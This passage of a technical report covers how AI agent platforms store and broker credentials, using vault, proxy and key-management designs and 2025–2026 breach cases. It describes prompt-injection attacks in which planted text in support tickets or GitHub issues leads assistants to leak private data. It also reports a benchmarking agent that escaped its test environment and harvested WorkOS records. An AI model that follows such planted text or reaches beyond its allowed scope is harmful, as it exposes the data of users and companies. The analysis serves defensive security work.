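If the customer's email is used to make the agent refund somebody else's order, every component still works as designed. Staff see a closed ticket, and the log shows a permitted refund with a valid order number. An investigator has to compare the email with the refund request to see that the agent acted for the wrong person.

Some set-ups, such as Microsoft's separate agent service, don't keep the two together in the workflow log, so the shop would need that service's records to work out why the agent chose the refund.

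A demonstration from June 2025 closely resembles the shop's situation. Willison (2025) describes how the security company Cato tested the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes software for support and project teams. An outsider who has no account with internal access submits a support ticket containing planted instructions. An employee then asks an AI assistant to work on the ticket, and the assistant follows the instructions with the employee's internal permissions. It can write internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

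AuthZed, which sells authorization software, describes a similar attack through GitHub's MCP server in its timeline of MCP breaches. Instructions in a public issue (a note anyone can post on a project) led an agent to put private information into a public pull request (a proposed code change). AuthZed blames the combination of untrusted text and a token that gave access to too much. If the token had been limited to the public project, the agent would have had no private information to reveal, even if it had followed the instructions.

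The GitHub case, although it appears in that timeline, was also a demonstration by researchers. The best-documented examples of this route are therefore tests, which show that the attack works but not how often criminals use it. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare, because a company that keeps only its workflow log might never notice one.

### Asana's cross-customer exposure

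Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that lets AI assistants search a company's projects, create tasks and write reports. On 4 June, Asana discovered that the server could give users data from other organisations. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data* attributes this to a flaw in how the server separated customers, so no attacker was involved.

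According to Nudge Security, Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, project and team information, comments and uploaded files, limited to what the MCP user had permission to see. The estimate does not mean that outsiders read the data of 1,000 companies.

Asana notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after it found the flaw, and brought the server back the next day, according to a timeline by Adversa AI, a security vendor. Asana required customers to reconnect manually so that they could decide when to resume.

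The shop would have had trouble noticing a fault like this. A person who found a stranger's name on a project page would know that something was wrong, but an assistant might include the stranger's task in a weekly summary that reads normally. The shop's log would show a valid request and a successful reply, because only the content of the reply was wrong.

Only Asana could reliably check whether the organisation that had requested data was the one that owned it. Customers therefore depended on the company that had made the mistake to find out whether it had affected them. UpGuard, another security company, reports that Asana let customers request logs and other information about their MCP users. Asana also asked them to check what they had accessed through the server in recent weeks and to "immediately delete" anything that belonged to another organisation. This deletion relied on recipients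 being honest and knowing where an assistant might have pasted the data.

Lyons (2025) relays advice from UpGuard's Greg Pollock to "log everything", especially queries written by language models, and to keep tenants (a platform's separate customers) strictly apart. Customers can keep better logs themselves, which would help most if they included replies as well as queries. Asana was responsible for keeping tenants apart, and customers could at most have limited the data at risk by connecting the server through accounts with access to only a few projects.

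### WorkOS and the escaped test agent

WorkOS sells login and access-control software, including authentication for MCP servers. Its sales and customer-facing teams used an internal tool that collected account information from several systems. On 30 October 2026, an employee noticed unusually high usage of one of those systems, and the company traced it to the tool. *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), which WorkOS published three days later, reported that someone had used "an AI-assisted offensive security framework" to probe and exploit the company's systems. It also warned about the growing number of attacks that use AI agents.

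Four days later, WorkOS gave a different explanation. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that a security researcher had read the first notice and accepted responsibility. The researcher had been running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX, an attack framework, when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. Nobody had meant it to interact with WorkOS. An independent forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's request details and timestamps matched WorkOS's logs. The researcher also said that all the data had been deleted and that nobody else had received it, but WorkOS can't prove either claim from its logs.

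The agent needed little skill to get in because anyone on the internet could reach the tool's API, which accepted a predictable credential meant for local development. The LiteLLM gateways that still accepted the example key from the setup guide had a similar weakness. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger protections, but not this one.

The first confirmed access was on 25 October. On 30 October, the agent retrieved records in bulk, which it could do quickly because the tool had no rate limit. WorkOS's monitoring missed both events, and the employee noticed the high usage only after the bulk retrieval had ended.

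The exposed data included business contact details, account histories, information about customers' use of WorkOS products, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. A few support messages contained the email addresses of customers' own users. WorkOS found no evidence that anyone had reached its application data or production services.

The tool already had connections to the sales and support systems, so the agent could retrieve their data without obtaining their credentials. WorkOS revoked or replaced those credentials anyway. Its logs recorded what the agent had requested but not why. For several days the requests looked like a criminal's, and they might still look that way if the researcher had not explained them.

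The case only partly matches that of an agent with no hostile instruction, because a benchmark of hacking ability normally tells an agent to break into something, even if only a test system. A closer match would be a support agent that searched for a delivery date, found an unprotected warehouse tool and started using it. Still, WorkOS lost data to an agent that nobody had directed at it, and requiring a login with a strong credential would have stopped that agent whatever its instructions.

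### Phishing through n8n's addresses

Attackers can also exploit a platform's reputation without compromising it or any agent. Anyone can register for a free n8n account and get a web address on n8n's domain. Cisco Talos' *The n8n n8mare* (2026) reports phishing emails that used such addresses between October 2025 and March 2026. The links led to webhooks, which are addresses that start a workflow when contacted and can return a web page to the visitor.

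One campaign sent emails that appeared to share a Microsoft OneDrive folder. The link opened a page on n8n's domain where visitors had to show they were human before they could download a file. The file came from another server, but the browser identified n8n as the source. It installed a modified version of a legitimate remote-administration program, which gave the attackers continuing access to the computer. Other emails contained an invisible image that loaded from an n8n address, which let the sender see who had opened the message.

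Cisco Talos counted 686% more emails with n8n webhook links in March 2026 than in January 2025. It attributes only part of the rise to abuse, and n8n's growing popularity presumably explains some of the rest, so the figure doesn't measure the growth of phishing. The techniques it describes don't need an agent and would have worked on an ordinary web host with a trusted name, although Cisco Talos calls them abuse of an "agentic AI" platform.

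The recipient sees a link to a known business service, and n8n's logs record a customer's workflow running as its owner built it. Blocking n8n's whole domain would stop these emails from working, but it would also break a company's own legitimate workflows. Cisco Talos therefore recommends looking for unusual behaviour, such as a computer contacting n8n when no approved workflow requires it.

### Whether agents make these breaches worse

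People who argue that agents make breaches worse point to agents' speed, broad permissions and unpredictable behaviour. One way to test this against the cases is to ask whether each breach would have done less harm with an ordinary script in the agent's place.

The cases give little evidence that agents' speed made a difference. Agents work faster than people, but a script is usually faster than an agent because it doesn't wait for a model between steps. The attackers used a script to empty Binance's wallets. At WorkOS, five days passed between the agent's first access and the bulk retrieval, and any program could have sent the rapid requests at the end.

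However, an agent may work out its next step much faster than a person writing a new script. In its first notice, WorkOS makes this point about attackers' agents, which can choose follow-up actions based on how a target responds. The WorkOS incident is consistent with this because the agent found the tool and logged in without a person guiding it. But a simple scanner that tries common passwords might have done the same.

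The case for broader permissions is somewhat better. A script's author knows in advance which actions the script will take, but an agent that chooses its own actions needs permission for everything it might reasonably have to do. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, acknowledged that the company had loosened some permissions during its AI push and said it would now tighten them.

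That is rare public evidence of a company relaxing access controls while adopting AI. But the permissions belonged to employees, and the report doesn't link them to the theft. Segal's list of the attack's steps includes an overly broad permission to deploy code, but nobody has shown that it dated from the AI push. The figures on shared keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite are also limited, because they don't include a comparison with scripts, which companies ran on shared keys long before they had agents.

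At Asana, the agents' permissions limited the damage, because the server could expose only what an MCP user was allowed to see. An ordinary integration with the same flaw would have leaked the same data. An agent adds to the harm afterwards if it copies that data into summaries and messages that are hard to find again.

The best-documented difference in the cases is that agents are unpredictable. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that proves which agent is calling doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their prompt injection tests, about one combination in fifteen had a different outcome. A support agent can therefore handle a suspicious email correctly in a test and still lose the company money when it receives the same email later.

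The WorkOS incident is the clearest of this kind. An agent that chooses its own targets leaves no list of addresses to check, and the researcher learned where this one had gone only after WorkOS published its notice. A conventional scanner can also reach the wrong company if someone gives it the wrong list, but the error is then visible in the list.

Replacing the agent with a script would do the most to prevent attacks that use planted text. A script that copied the Atlassian ticket into another system would have copied the planted instructions without following them. Agents clearly add a risk here that conventional automation doesn't have, although the evidence comes mainly from demonstrations. The largest confirmed losses came from stolen credentials, which would have worked just as well against a company that used no agents.

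## How external vaults and credential brokers work

When the shop's agent issues a refund, some program has to hold the Stripe key in plaintext (readable form). A vault or broker can't prevent this, but it can change which program holds the plaintext, for how long, and how many other credentials an attacker would find in the same place. The shop could use one or more of four arrangements: the platform's own database, an external vault, a broker that issues short-lived credentials, or a proxy that attaches the credential outside the platform.

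### Keys in the platform's own database

By default, n8n stores encrypted credentials in its database and also holds the means to decrypt them. During a refund, it decrypts the Stripe key, which is then readable in n8n's memory.

n8n 3.0 turns on its replaceable data key by default. Replacing the key offers limited protection, because n8n re-encrypts an old record only when somebody next updates it. If someone steals the master key, n8n tells owners to build a new installation with a new database, move their workflows and credentials to it, and replace every credential at the service that issued it. The last step is necessary because the thief may have an old copy of the database, which the stolen key will always open.

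### Secrets that n8n fetches from a vault

n8n's Enterprise edition can read secrets from a vault instead. n8n's *Use external secret stores* lists six supported products, including HashiCorp Vault, 1Password and the secrets manager from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An administrator gives n8n a login for the vault and replaces the Stripe key in n8n with a reference to its name there.

The database then contains only the reference, but n8n still handles the plaintext. According to n8n's *External secrets*, the platform checks the vault for updates every 300 seconds by default, and the values it fetched earlier stay available if an update is slow. n8n therefore seems to keep readable copies between runs, so an intruder could find the Stripe key in memory even when no refund is being processed. The routine fetches probably also make the vault's log less useful, since it would show n8n reading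 the key regularly, whether or not a workflow used it.

n8n also has to keep its login for the vault somewhere. It encrypts its vault connections in its own database, so an intruder with that database and the master key can log in to the vault directly. On AWS, n8n can use an identity that AWS assigns to the machine, which leaves no password to steal, but an intruder on the machine can use that identity too.

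AWS customers can, for example, restrict n8n's login to secrets whose names begin with "n8n". Without such a limit, an attacker who takes over n8n could also get payroll secrets that are in the same vault but were never stored in n8n's database.

A vault suits a fixed value such as the Stripe key, but OAuth tokens, including the mailbox token, would probably stay in n8n's own database. n8n replaces these tokens as they expire, and the AWS permissions it requests let it read secrets but not write them, so it couldn't save a new token to AWS. Its documentation also lists OAuth tokens among the data it encrypts in its database.

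n8n's vault feature has had its own flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-33722 Detail* describes a flaw that let logged-in users read a secret in plaintext by guessing its name, even if they lacked permission to list the vault's secrets. n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.23 and 2.6.4, then disclosed two more flaws on 22 July 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59254* (2026) describes one that let project editors read vault secrets through workflow expressions, where n8n should not have made them available. Releases 2.27.4 and 2.28.1 are among those that fix it. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-59259* (2026), the permission check and the expression engine interpreted the same text differently, so a user could get a forbidden reference past the check. All three flaws affect only installations connected to a vault, so a company that adds a vault but doesn't keep n8n updated could make some secrets easier for its own staff to read.

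### Brokers that issue short-lived credentials

A vault of this kind gives n8n the same Stripe key every time. A broker can instead use a long-lived credential to obtain a temporary one, and give n8n only the temporary one. The large cloud companies all issue temporary credentials, and HashiCorp recommends having its vault create credentials for agents on demand.

The broker handles the long-lived credential in plaintext while it obtains the temporary one, and the agent's program holds the temporary one in plaintext until it expires. Someone who copies a five-minute token and leaves has at most five minutes to use it, but an intruder who stays on the machine can keep requesting new ones.

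*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes one company's gateway for model calls, where a token service converts an employee's login into a signed token. The token never outlasts that login, so renewal can't extend access beyond the point where the employee has to log in again.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker for agents that pass tasks to one another. At each handover, the broker issues a new short-lived token with narrower permissions, tied to the receiving agent's identity. Revoking a token also cancels those derived from it. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the agent's identity, so a copied token is useless without the matching identity. Most outside services don't make this check.

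### Proxies that attach the credential

A proxy keeps even the temporary credential away from the agent. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* follows one request through Agent Vault, the company's own broker. The agent builds an ordinary GitHub request, but with a placeholder instead of the token. The machine's network settings send the request to the proxy, which identifies the agent, finds the rule for GitHub, decrypts the real token and substitutes it for the placeholder. GitHub receives a normal request, and the agent gets the reply.

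"Agent" in this literature means the whole program around the model, including its files and memory. The Stripe key never reaches the shop's model in any of the four arrangements, because n8n attaches it to the request. The proxy makes more difference for a coding agent, which can run commands and may therefore find any key on its machine. To get the same benefit, the shop would have to put the proxy between n8n and Stripe, so that n8n never held the key either.

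Infisical advises running the proxy on a separate machine, because two containers on the same machine share an operating-system kernel and one kernel flaw could let the agent reach the proxy's secrets. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that instead places the proxy in a container beside each agent. This avoids the delay of calling another machine, which matters when an agent makes hundreds of calls in a row, but by Infisical's reasoning the agent and proxy then need a further barrier between them. The healthcare team had good reason to centralise its credentials, because an audit had found them scattered across login scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

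The proxy must not be reachable from the internet, since a stranger who could reach it might be able to make authenticated calls. Infisical's broker replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, so users don't have to configure the broker for each service's login format. Replacing the placeholder only where the service expects a credential would be safer, because services store and display other parts of a request.

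Infisical, which sells software for this purpose, lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain as having also built versions of the pattern. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a vault that likewise keeps reusable credentials out of the agent's code.

| Arrangement | Where the plaintext exists, and when | What an intruder on the platform can copy |
|---|---|---|
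| Platform's own database | In the platform, when a workflow uses the credential | Every stored credential |
| External vault, as n8n uses it | In the vault when it releases a secret, and in the platform, apparently between runs too | Every secret the platform's vault login can read |
| Broker issuing short-lived credentials | Long-lived credential in the broker while it issues a temporary one, which the platform holds until expiry | Temporary credentials, and new ones for as long as the intruder stays |
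| Proxy | In the proxy, during each call | No credentials, but the intruder can send requests through the proxy |

### The Credential Broker for Agents draft

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, March 2026) proposes a common design for such brokers, with three models that differ in what the agent receives.

| Model | What the agent receives | Main drawback | Hartman's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
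| A: proxy | No credential | Every call takes two network hops, and a failed proxy stops them all | Use where the service can't verify who holds a token |
| B: minting | A temporary token | The agent's memory holds a working credential, and the service has to support temporary tokens | Use by default |
| C: wrapping | The real long-lived credential, which the broker schedules for revocation | If revocation fails, the credential keeps working | Use only for old services with no alternative |

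The design divides the broker into a policy decision point, which decides whether a request may go ahead without ever handling credentials, and a credential delivery point, which fetches and issues credentials but never makes policy.

To get a token, the agent presents a short-lived certificate to prove its identity and a signed request naming the service, the action, the resource and how long it needs access. The policy decision point compares these with its rules and with the agent's usual behaviour. It may approve the request at once, ask a person to approve it, or also require that person to confirm with a security key. If the request is approved, the decision point sends a signed approval to the delivery point, which takes the long-lived credential from the vault, uses it to create a token that can't be renewed, and erases the credential from memory.

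The agent's request also includes a written reason, which investigators can read after an incident. The policy decision point must ignore it, because an agent under an attacker's influence could write a persuasive one. If the audit log is unavailable, the broker must issue nothing. Hartman also wants the network to block direct connections from agents to the services, because a compromised agent can't be relied on to use the broker.

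Hartman calls the delivery point "the highest-value target in the architecture" and rates its compromise as critical. The delivery point has to read a real credential to mint a token from it, and Hartman concedes that this brief exposure is unavoidable in the minting model.

Separating approval from delivery helps protect against a compromised delivery point, but less than Hartman's draft suggests. Hartman counts it as a protection because it prevents approval of arbitrary requests, but the delivery point also checks the approvals. An attacker who controls it could skip that check and request any credential the delivery point is allowed to read from the vault. To prevent this, the vault would have to verify the approval itself. The draft instead relies on the vault's access policies to limit which credentials the delivery point can read.

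The proposal is an individual submission, not a standard. Hartman submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but it had not entered any of the IETF's publication streams. Such drafts expire within six months unless someone updates them, and this one reached its expiry date on 30 September 2026, apparently without a second version. In July, Sweeney (2026) also submitted an individual draft on a related protocol, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*.

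Christian Posta, who works on the commercial version of a gateway called agentgateway, thinks Hartman chose the wrong default and recommends the proxy for most companies today. Hartman relies on DPoP, which ties a token to a key held by the client, to make stolen temporary tokens useless. Posta replies in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that DPoP works only if the service checks for that key on every request, and that most services don't. For many services, a broker also can't turn a company login into a token for a particular user, so the user has to approve access in a browser and someone has to store the resulting token.

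Posta's product is such a proxy, but the argument holds up for the services the shop's agents would use. The argument is weaker for the large clouds, which already issue temporary credentials and where a proxy could become a bottleneck. Posta also acknowledges the drawback that the gateway's database ends up holding every user's tokens.

### CapSeal

A proxy that forwards any request still lets a misled agent do a lot with a credential it can't see. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that grants permission for one narrow kind of action at a time, in the tradition of the capabilities Hardy preferred.

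The agent opens a session with the broker, which runs on the same machine, and then asks for a handle. The handle might permit a single type of web request, to one address, with a body in a set format. To use it, the agent submits the contents of the request. The broker checks that the handle belongs to this session, hasn't expired and is within its quota, and that the message isn't a replay of an earlier one. The broker adds the credential and sends the request only if these checks pass and the request fits the permitted form. It then removes credentials from the reply and records the event in a log designed to reveal tampering.

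CapSeal is stricter about SSH, the system for logging in to other machines. It runs the command itself, and only if the command matches an approved template and the remote machine proves its identity. A broker could instead let the agent use an SSH key without seeing it, but this would give the agent open-ended access to other machines.

Jin and colleagues built a prototype of CapSeal and compared it with two systems that gave the agent an API key directly. When they prompted agents to reveal the key, it leaked in every trial of the other two systems and in none with CapSeal. The design nearly guarantees this result, because CapSeal never gives the agent the key.

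The experiment can't show that CapSeal's narrow permissions prevented anything, because no agent in any of the three systems succeeded in using a credential outside its permitted scope. The SSH secrets didn't leak from the comparison systems either. CapSeal added 0.149 milliseconds to a typical web request in a local test, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. The design does not protect against someone with full control of the machine, who could read the broker's memory.

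### Envelope encryption

Both CapSeal and the proxies leave a component that can read many credentials, so the next problem is how to protect that component's store. The usual starting point is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. A data key *d* encrypts the credential, and a master key *k* encrypts the data key:

- ciphertext = Encrypt(*d*, credential)
- wrapped key = Encrypt(*k*, *d*)

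The store keeps the encrypted credential together with *d*, which is encrypted under *k*. To read the credential, a program uses *k* to decrypt *d*, then uses *d* to decrypt the credential. In AWS's description of the scheme, *k* is the long-term key and each message has its own key.

The second layer lets the master key stay inside a key-management service, a separate system that encrypts and decrypts on request without releasing the master key. This works because the master key only has to process small data keys. AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that AWS KMS, Amazon's key-management service, can create a data key and return it in both plaintext and encrypted form. The customer encrypts the data with the plaintext copy and stores the encrypted copy beside the encrypted data.

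Two layers give little protection if both keys are within an intruder's reach, as they usually are in n8n.

### Three places for the decision to decrypt

In agentgateway's commercial version, one component forwards the agent's calls and another, the controller, stores and decrypts users' tokens. In an August 2026 follow-up post, Posta considers how many tokens an attacker could read after taking over the controller, and describes three modes of operation.

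Mode one stores the master key in the same cluster as the controller, which reads it at startup. A stolen copy of the database is still useless by itself. But an attacker who has taken over the controller can copy both the master key and the database, then decrypt the whole database elsewhere. The decryption leaves no record, and the company can't take the key back. Mode one is the product's default, although Posta advises against ever using it in production.

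In mode two, the master key stays in AWS KMS. Each time the controller needs a credential, it sends KMS a wrapped data key. KMS checks the controller's permission, returns the key unwrapped and logs the request. An attacker can no longer steal the master key, and the company can stop further decryption by withdrawing the controller's permission. But an attacker who remains in the controller can keep requesting data keys until they have read the whole store. Posta suggests setting alarms for unusual decryption rates and planting decoy credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to read.

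In mode three, the controller has no standing permission to decrypt. It has to get a short-lived grant for each request from a separate broker:

1. The gateway receives a user's call and signs a proof that the request is live. The proof works once and expires after about 30 seconds.
2. The controller finds the encrypted credential and sends the broker the proof and the user's identity token.
3. The broker verifies both, applies its policy and works out which user's credentials the request concerns.
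4. The broker tells KMS to let the controller decrypt a data key for that user and that service only.
5. KMS compares the grant with the owner recorded when the credential was stored. If they match, it returns the data key.

The broker has no database and can't decrypt anything, while the controller can't issue grants. This closes the gap in Hartman's draft, because KMS does the final check and a compromised controller can't skip it. Posta explains that the company couldn't replace the broker with a fixed rule in KMS. KMS can identify only the controller as the caller, and a fixed rule can't require the owner to match the user making the current request.

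An attacker who takes over both the controller and the broker can create grants for anyone, which brings the company back to mode two. Posta also assumes that the gateway has not been compromised. The gateway signs the proofs and has access to each live token, so an attacker who controlled both the gateway and the controller could presumably open the credentials of any user whose identity token they had. Mode three is slower and harder to run. Posta has since written about the point at which KMS grants stop scaling.

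### Composio's customer-held keys

*Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, September 2026) describes how Composio was protecting tokens less than four months after it disclosed its breach. By default, Composio encrypts each project's tokens with a separate key and protects those keys with a master key in its AWS KMS. It decrypts a token for one call, in a container that exists only for that call.

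Composio customers who want to control the keys can run a small proxy in their own cloud. Their key-management service holds the master key, and only the proxy handles plaintext. Composio still runs the system that manages the calls, but it can't decrypt the tokens. O'Leary writes that the option is available, though Composio has to set it up with each customer.

Both versions resemble mode two, since a key-management service holds the master key and O'Leary does not mention a separate broker that approves each decryption. They differ in whom an attacker would have to compromise. With customer-held keys, an attacker inside Composio would find only ciphertext, and taking over one customer's proxy would expose only that customer's tokens. But the proxy presumably acts on instructions from Composio, so an intruder at Composio might still be able to make calls with tokens they couldn't read.

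O'Leary also writes that when a customer revokes the master key, every credential "goes dead immediately". This is true of the encrypted copies, which nobody can then decrypt, but revoking the key does not disable a token that a thief has already copied in plaintext.

### A worked example

Suppose a token store holds 4,000 credentials, and for two hours an attacker controls the component that decrypts them. During that time, users' agents make 1,000 calls with 100 different credentials. These numbers are invented.

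| Mode | Credentials exposed | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| One: master key beside the data | 4,000 | Nothing |
| Two: master key in a key-management service, ten decryptions a second | 4,000, in 6 minutes 40 seconds | 4,000 decryptions, far above the normal rate |
| Three: a grant for each request | About 100 | Normal use |

The two hours barely affect the result for mode one, because the attacker needs only enough time to copy the database and the master key, and can then decrypt everything offline. If the attacker got the database alone, the loss would be zero.

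For mode two, an attacker held to an assumed limit of ten credentials a second would need 400 seconds to unlock all 4,000. The company would have to impose that limit itself. AWS (2024) raised the default quota for this kind of operation to 100,000 a second in its largest regions, which in principle would let an attacker unlock the whole store in 0.04 seconds. The network and the attacker's software would be slower than that, but the default quota offers no real protection.

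An alarm could reduce the loss if it led to a fast response. Normal use in the example is one decryption every seven seconds, so ten a second should stand out. AWS's *Request quotas* describes alarms that go off when requests reach a chosen percentage of the quota, but ten a second is only 0.01% of 100,000, so the company would need an alarm based on its own normal traffic. If staff withdrew the controller's permission five minutes after the attack began, the attacker would already have 3,000 credentials. An automatic cut-off after 30 seconds would limit the loss to 300, and staff could use the log to find which ones to replace. A patient attacker could spread the 4,000 decryptions over the full two hours, at about four times the normal rate, which might not trigger an alarm with a high threshold.

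For mode three, the estimate of 100 assumes that the gateway and the broker are intact, the attacker can't cause extra requests, and the controller has no decrypted tokens left over from before the attack. If the attacker also controlled the broker, all 4,000 credentials would be at risk again. Planted text that made users' agents call more services would raise the number, because each call would produce a valid grant. A longer attack would expose more credentials, eventually including every one in regular use.

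The thefts in mode three would be harder to spot than a bulk theft. The attacker only has to copy each token when the controller decrypts it for a genuine call, so the log would contain 1,000 ordinary requests. Posta's store also encrypts each user's access and refresh tokens together, so the attacker could get both and might keep access to those 100 accounts long after losing the controller.

The shop's refund workflow would need changes to fit mode three. An incoming email starts it, so there is no logged-in user whose identity the broker could verify. The shop could give the workflow its own identity, but if all the shop's workflows shared one identity, the ownership check would no longer stop one workflow from using another's credentials.

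## What tests and breaches show about vaulting

In October 2026, an attacker inside the hosting company Railway spent about two and a half hours requesting decrypted customer secrets, slightly longer than the hypothetical two-hour attack in the worked example. Most of the public evidence on how well encrypted storage protects secrets from an intruder comes from the 2026 breaches of Railway and two other hosting companies, Vercel and Northflank. The few published tests of vaults for agents come from the vaults' own developers.

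### The Corvic experiments

Corvic AI's vault works like a proxy. An agent's code receives only the name of a connector, and the platform adds the credential to requests to that connector's service. On 27 September 2026, Corvic's researchers ran test code inside the sandbox where agents' code normally runs. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports two experiments with a total of 16 probes. The researchers set a pass condition for each probe beforehand.

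In one experiment, code with a GitHub connector queried GitHub for the logged-in user and got a valid answer, although no token appeared in the code's environment variables or in the request it had prepared. The code then sent requests to OpenAI and to two echo services, which send back whatever they receive. The echo services received no GitHub token, and OpenAI rejected its request because it contained no credential.

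The other experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The code searched 12 places where programs often keep credentials and found none. It also tried two internal cloud addresses that can issue credentials for the machine, but neither responded.

All 16 probes met the expected security outcome, but the FRED connector didn't work. Corvic's vault was set to send the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned a missing-key error. The researchers report this as a functional failure with a secure outcome.

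The failure also makes the experiment's other results less informative. The researchers had paired their leak tests with a call that should succeed, because a sandbox with no network access would pass every leak test. The FRED sandbox did have network access, but no successful call showed that the vault was attaching a key, so the vault may have passed the echo-service test only because it never sent one. The GitHub experiment doesn't have this problem.

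The researchers also rated eight threats with and without the vault. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running program | 20 | 4 |
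| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgments about their own company's product, not measured frequencies, so a drop from 25 to 4 doesn't mean 84% fewer leaks. The order is more informative than the numbers, partly because it includes results that don't help sell the product. For example, over-privileged connectors improve least relative to their starting score, because a token with write permission keeps it wherever it is stored.

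None of the 16 probes was an attempt to mislead a model, so the experiments don't support the drop from 25 to 12 for prompt injection. The researchers say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection benchmark against the vault. They also did not verify how Corvic encrypts stored tokens, how it separates customers or whether its logs are complete. An intruder inside a hosting company would test protections like these.

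### Sensitive and ordinary variables at Vercel

Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its customers store API keys and passwords there as environment variables. At the time of the breach, a customer could mark a variable as "sensitive". Vercel's *Sensitive env vars* explains that Vercel encrypted ordinary variables too, but anyone with access to the project could read them. The customer's program could use a sensitive variable, but nobody could view its value again, including the person who had entered it.

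The breach of April 2026 is therefore a rough natural experiment, in which one attacker had access to systems that treated two groups of secrets differently. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker used the compromise of Context.ai to take over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved through internal systems to "enumerate and decrypt non-sensitive environment variables". Vercel said the breach compromised only variables without the sensitive setting (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

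Accounts differ on whether Vercel had encrypted the ordinary variables. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) describes them as stored unencrypted, citing Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch. But SANS (2026), a security training organisation, quotes Rauch as saying that Vercel stores all customer variables "fully encrypted at rest", and an attacker has no need to decrypt plaintext. Vercel probably encrypted both kinds, and the important difference between them was whether its internal systems would return a readable value on request.

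This is encouraging evidence for write-only storage, but it has limits. Vercel's systems still had to decrypt sensitive variables for deployments, so an attacker who could deploy code to a customer's project could presumably have read them. The attacker may also have had enough ordinary variables and never tried to read the sensitive ones. Vercel told customers to check for suspicious deployments and to replace the ordinary variables first. The software company Trunk, a Vercel customer, replaced every secret it had stored there, sensitive or not, and found no sign of unauthorised access, according to its *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026).

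The first version of Trend Micro's report overstated the breach. It dated the start to June 2024 and implied that the attacker could read secrets across the whole platform. On 21 April, Trend Micro moved the start to February 2026, which cut the attack's length from 22 months to about two, and explained that the attacker could read ordinary variables only for teams whose access had been compromised. Vercel later found a small number of further compromised accounts, but its bulletin gives no total.

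Even a few teams can have many secrets. Trend Micro estimates that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500. One customer reported that OpenAI warned of a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, and that the key had existed only at Vercel. This is a single report, but it suggests that companies that issue keys may notice a breach before the platform announces it.

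The sensitive setting was off by default. Customers who left it off may have thought the values unimportant, as SiliconANGLE points out, or may have forgotten the setting. After the breach, Vercel changed its command-line tool to make new production variables sensitive by default. It later replaced the setting with a choice between "Config" and "Secret". According to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, the company also retired a policy that let a team force all new variables to be sensitive. Whoever adds a variable now has to classify it correctly.

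### Decryption at Railway

Railway, which also hosts applications, had encrypted its customers' variables in a production database. An attacker still got the decrypted values after breaking in twice within a day.

The first break-in began at 07:28 UTC on 20 October 2026. Cooper and colleagues report that the attacker used an unknown flaw to read files on a machine that built several customers' applications. One file contained a credential meant only for finishing builds, but Railway's internal task scheduler also accepted it. The scheduler kept records of earlier builds, including the variables passed to them. Antipov (2026), in *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы*, reports that the attacker read 353 of these records. The attacker got the variables without attacking the encrypted database, because the scheduler had its own copies.

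The attacker also copied Railway's source code. An alert about unusual requests reached an engineer at 13:58, and Railway replaced the stolen credential at 17:28. Railway believed it had contained the attack and let customers build again. But the attacker could now use many AI agents at once to search the code for other ways in. Railway, citing Wiz, compares the attacker's software to ARTEX, the framework involved in the WorkOS incident.

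The second way in was a misconfigured login to Railway's cloud systems. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that the attacker used it to find credentials for the production database and information on how to decrypt the variables. According to Antipov, the attacker sent requests to Railway's key-management service from 04:42 to 07:14 on 21 October, mainly for AI providers' keys. These requests began nearly 15 hours after the first alert, while Railway's engineers were working on the incident in shifts. Prompt detection did not prevent them because the engineers didn't yet know everything the attacker had taken.

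Railway estimates that the attacker decrypted variables for up to 1.85% of its workspaces, or about 100,000, which implies roughly 5.4 million workspaces in all. EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026) stresses that this is an upper limit. The logs showed which environments the attacker might have decrypted, but not which values. If the attacker reached all 100,000 workspaces in those 152 minutes, it averaged about 11 a second.

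Encryption did not stop this because Railway has to be able to decrypt the variables itself. A customer's program may restart when nobody is there to type a password, and Railway then has to supply the program's keys in readable form. Some part of Railway's system must always have permission to request those keys, so an intruder who gains that permission can get the readable keys too.

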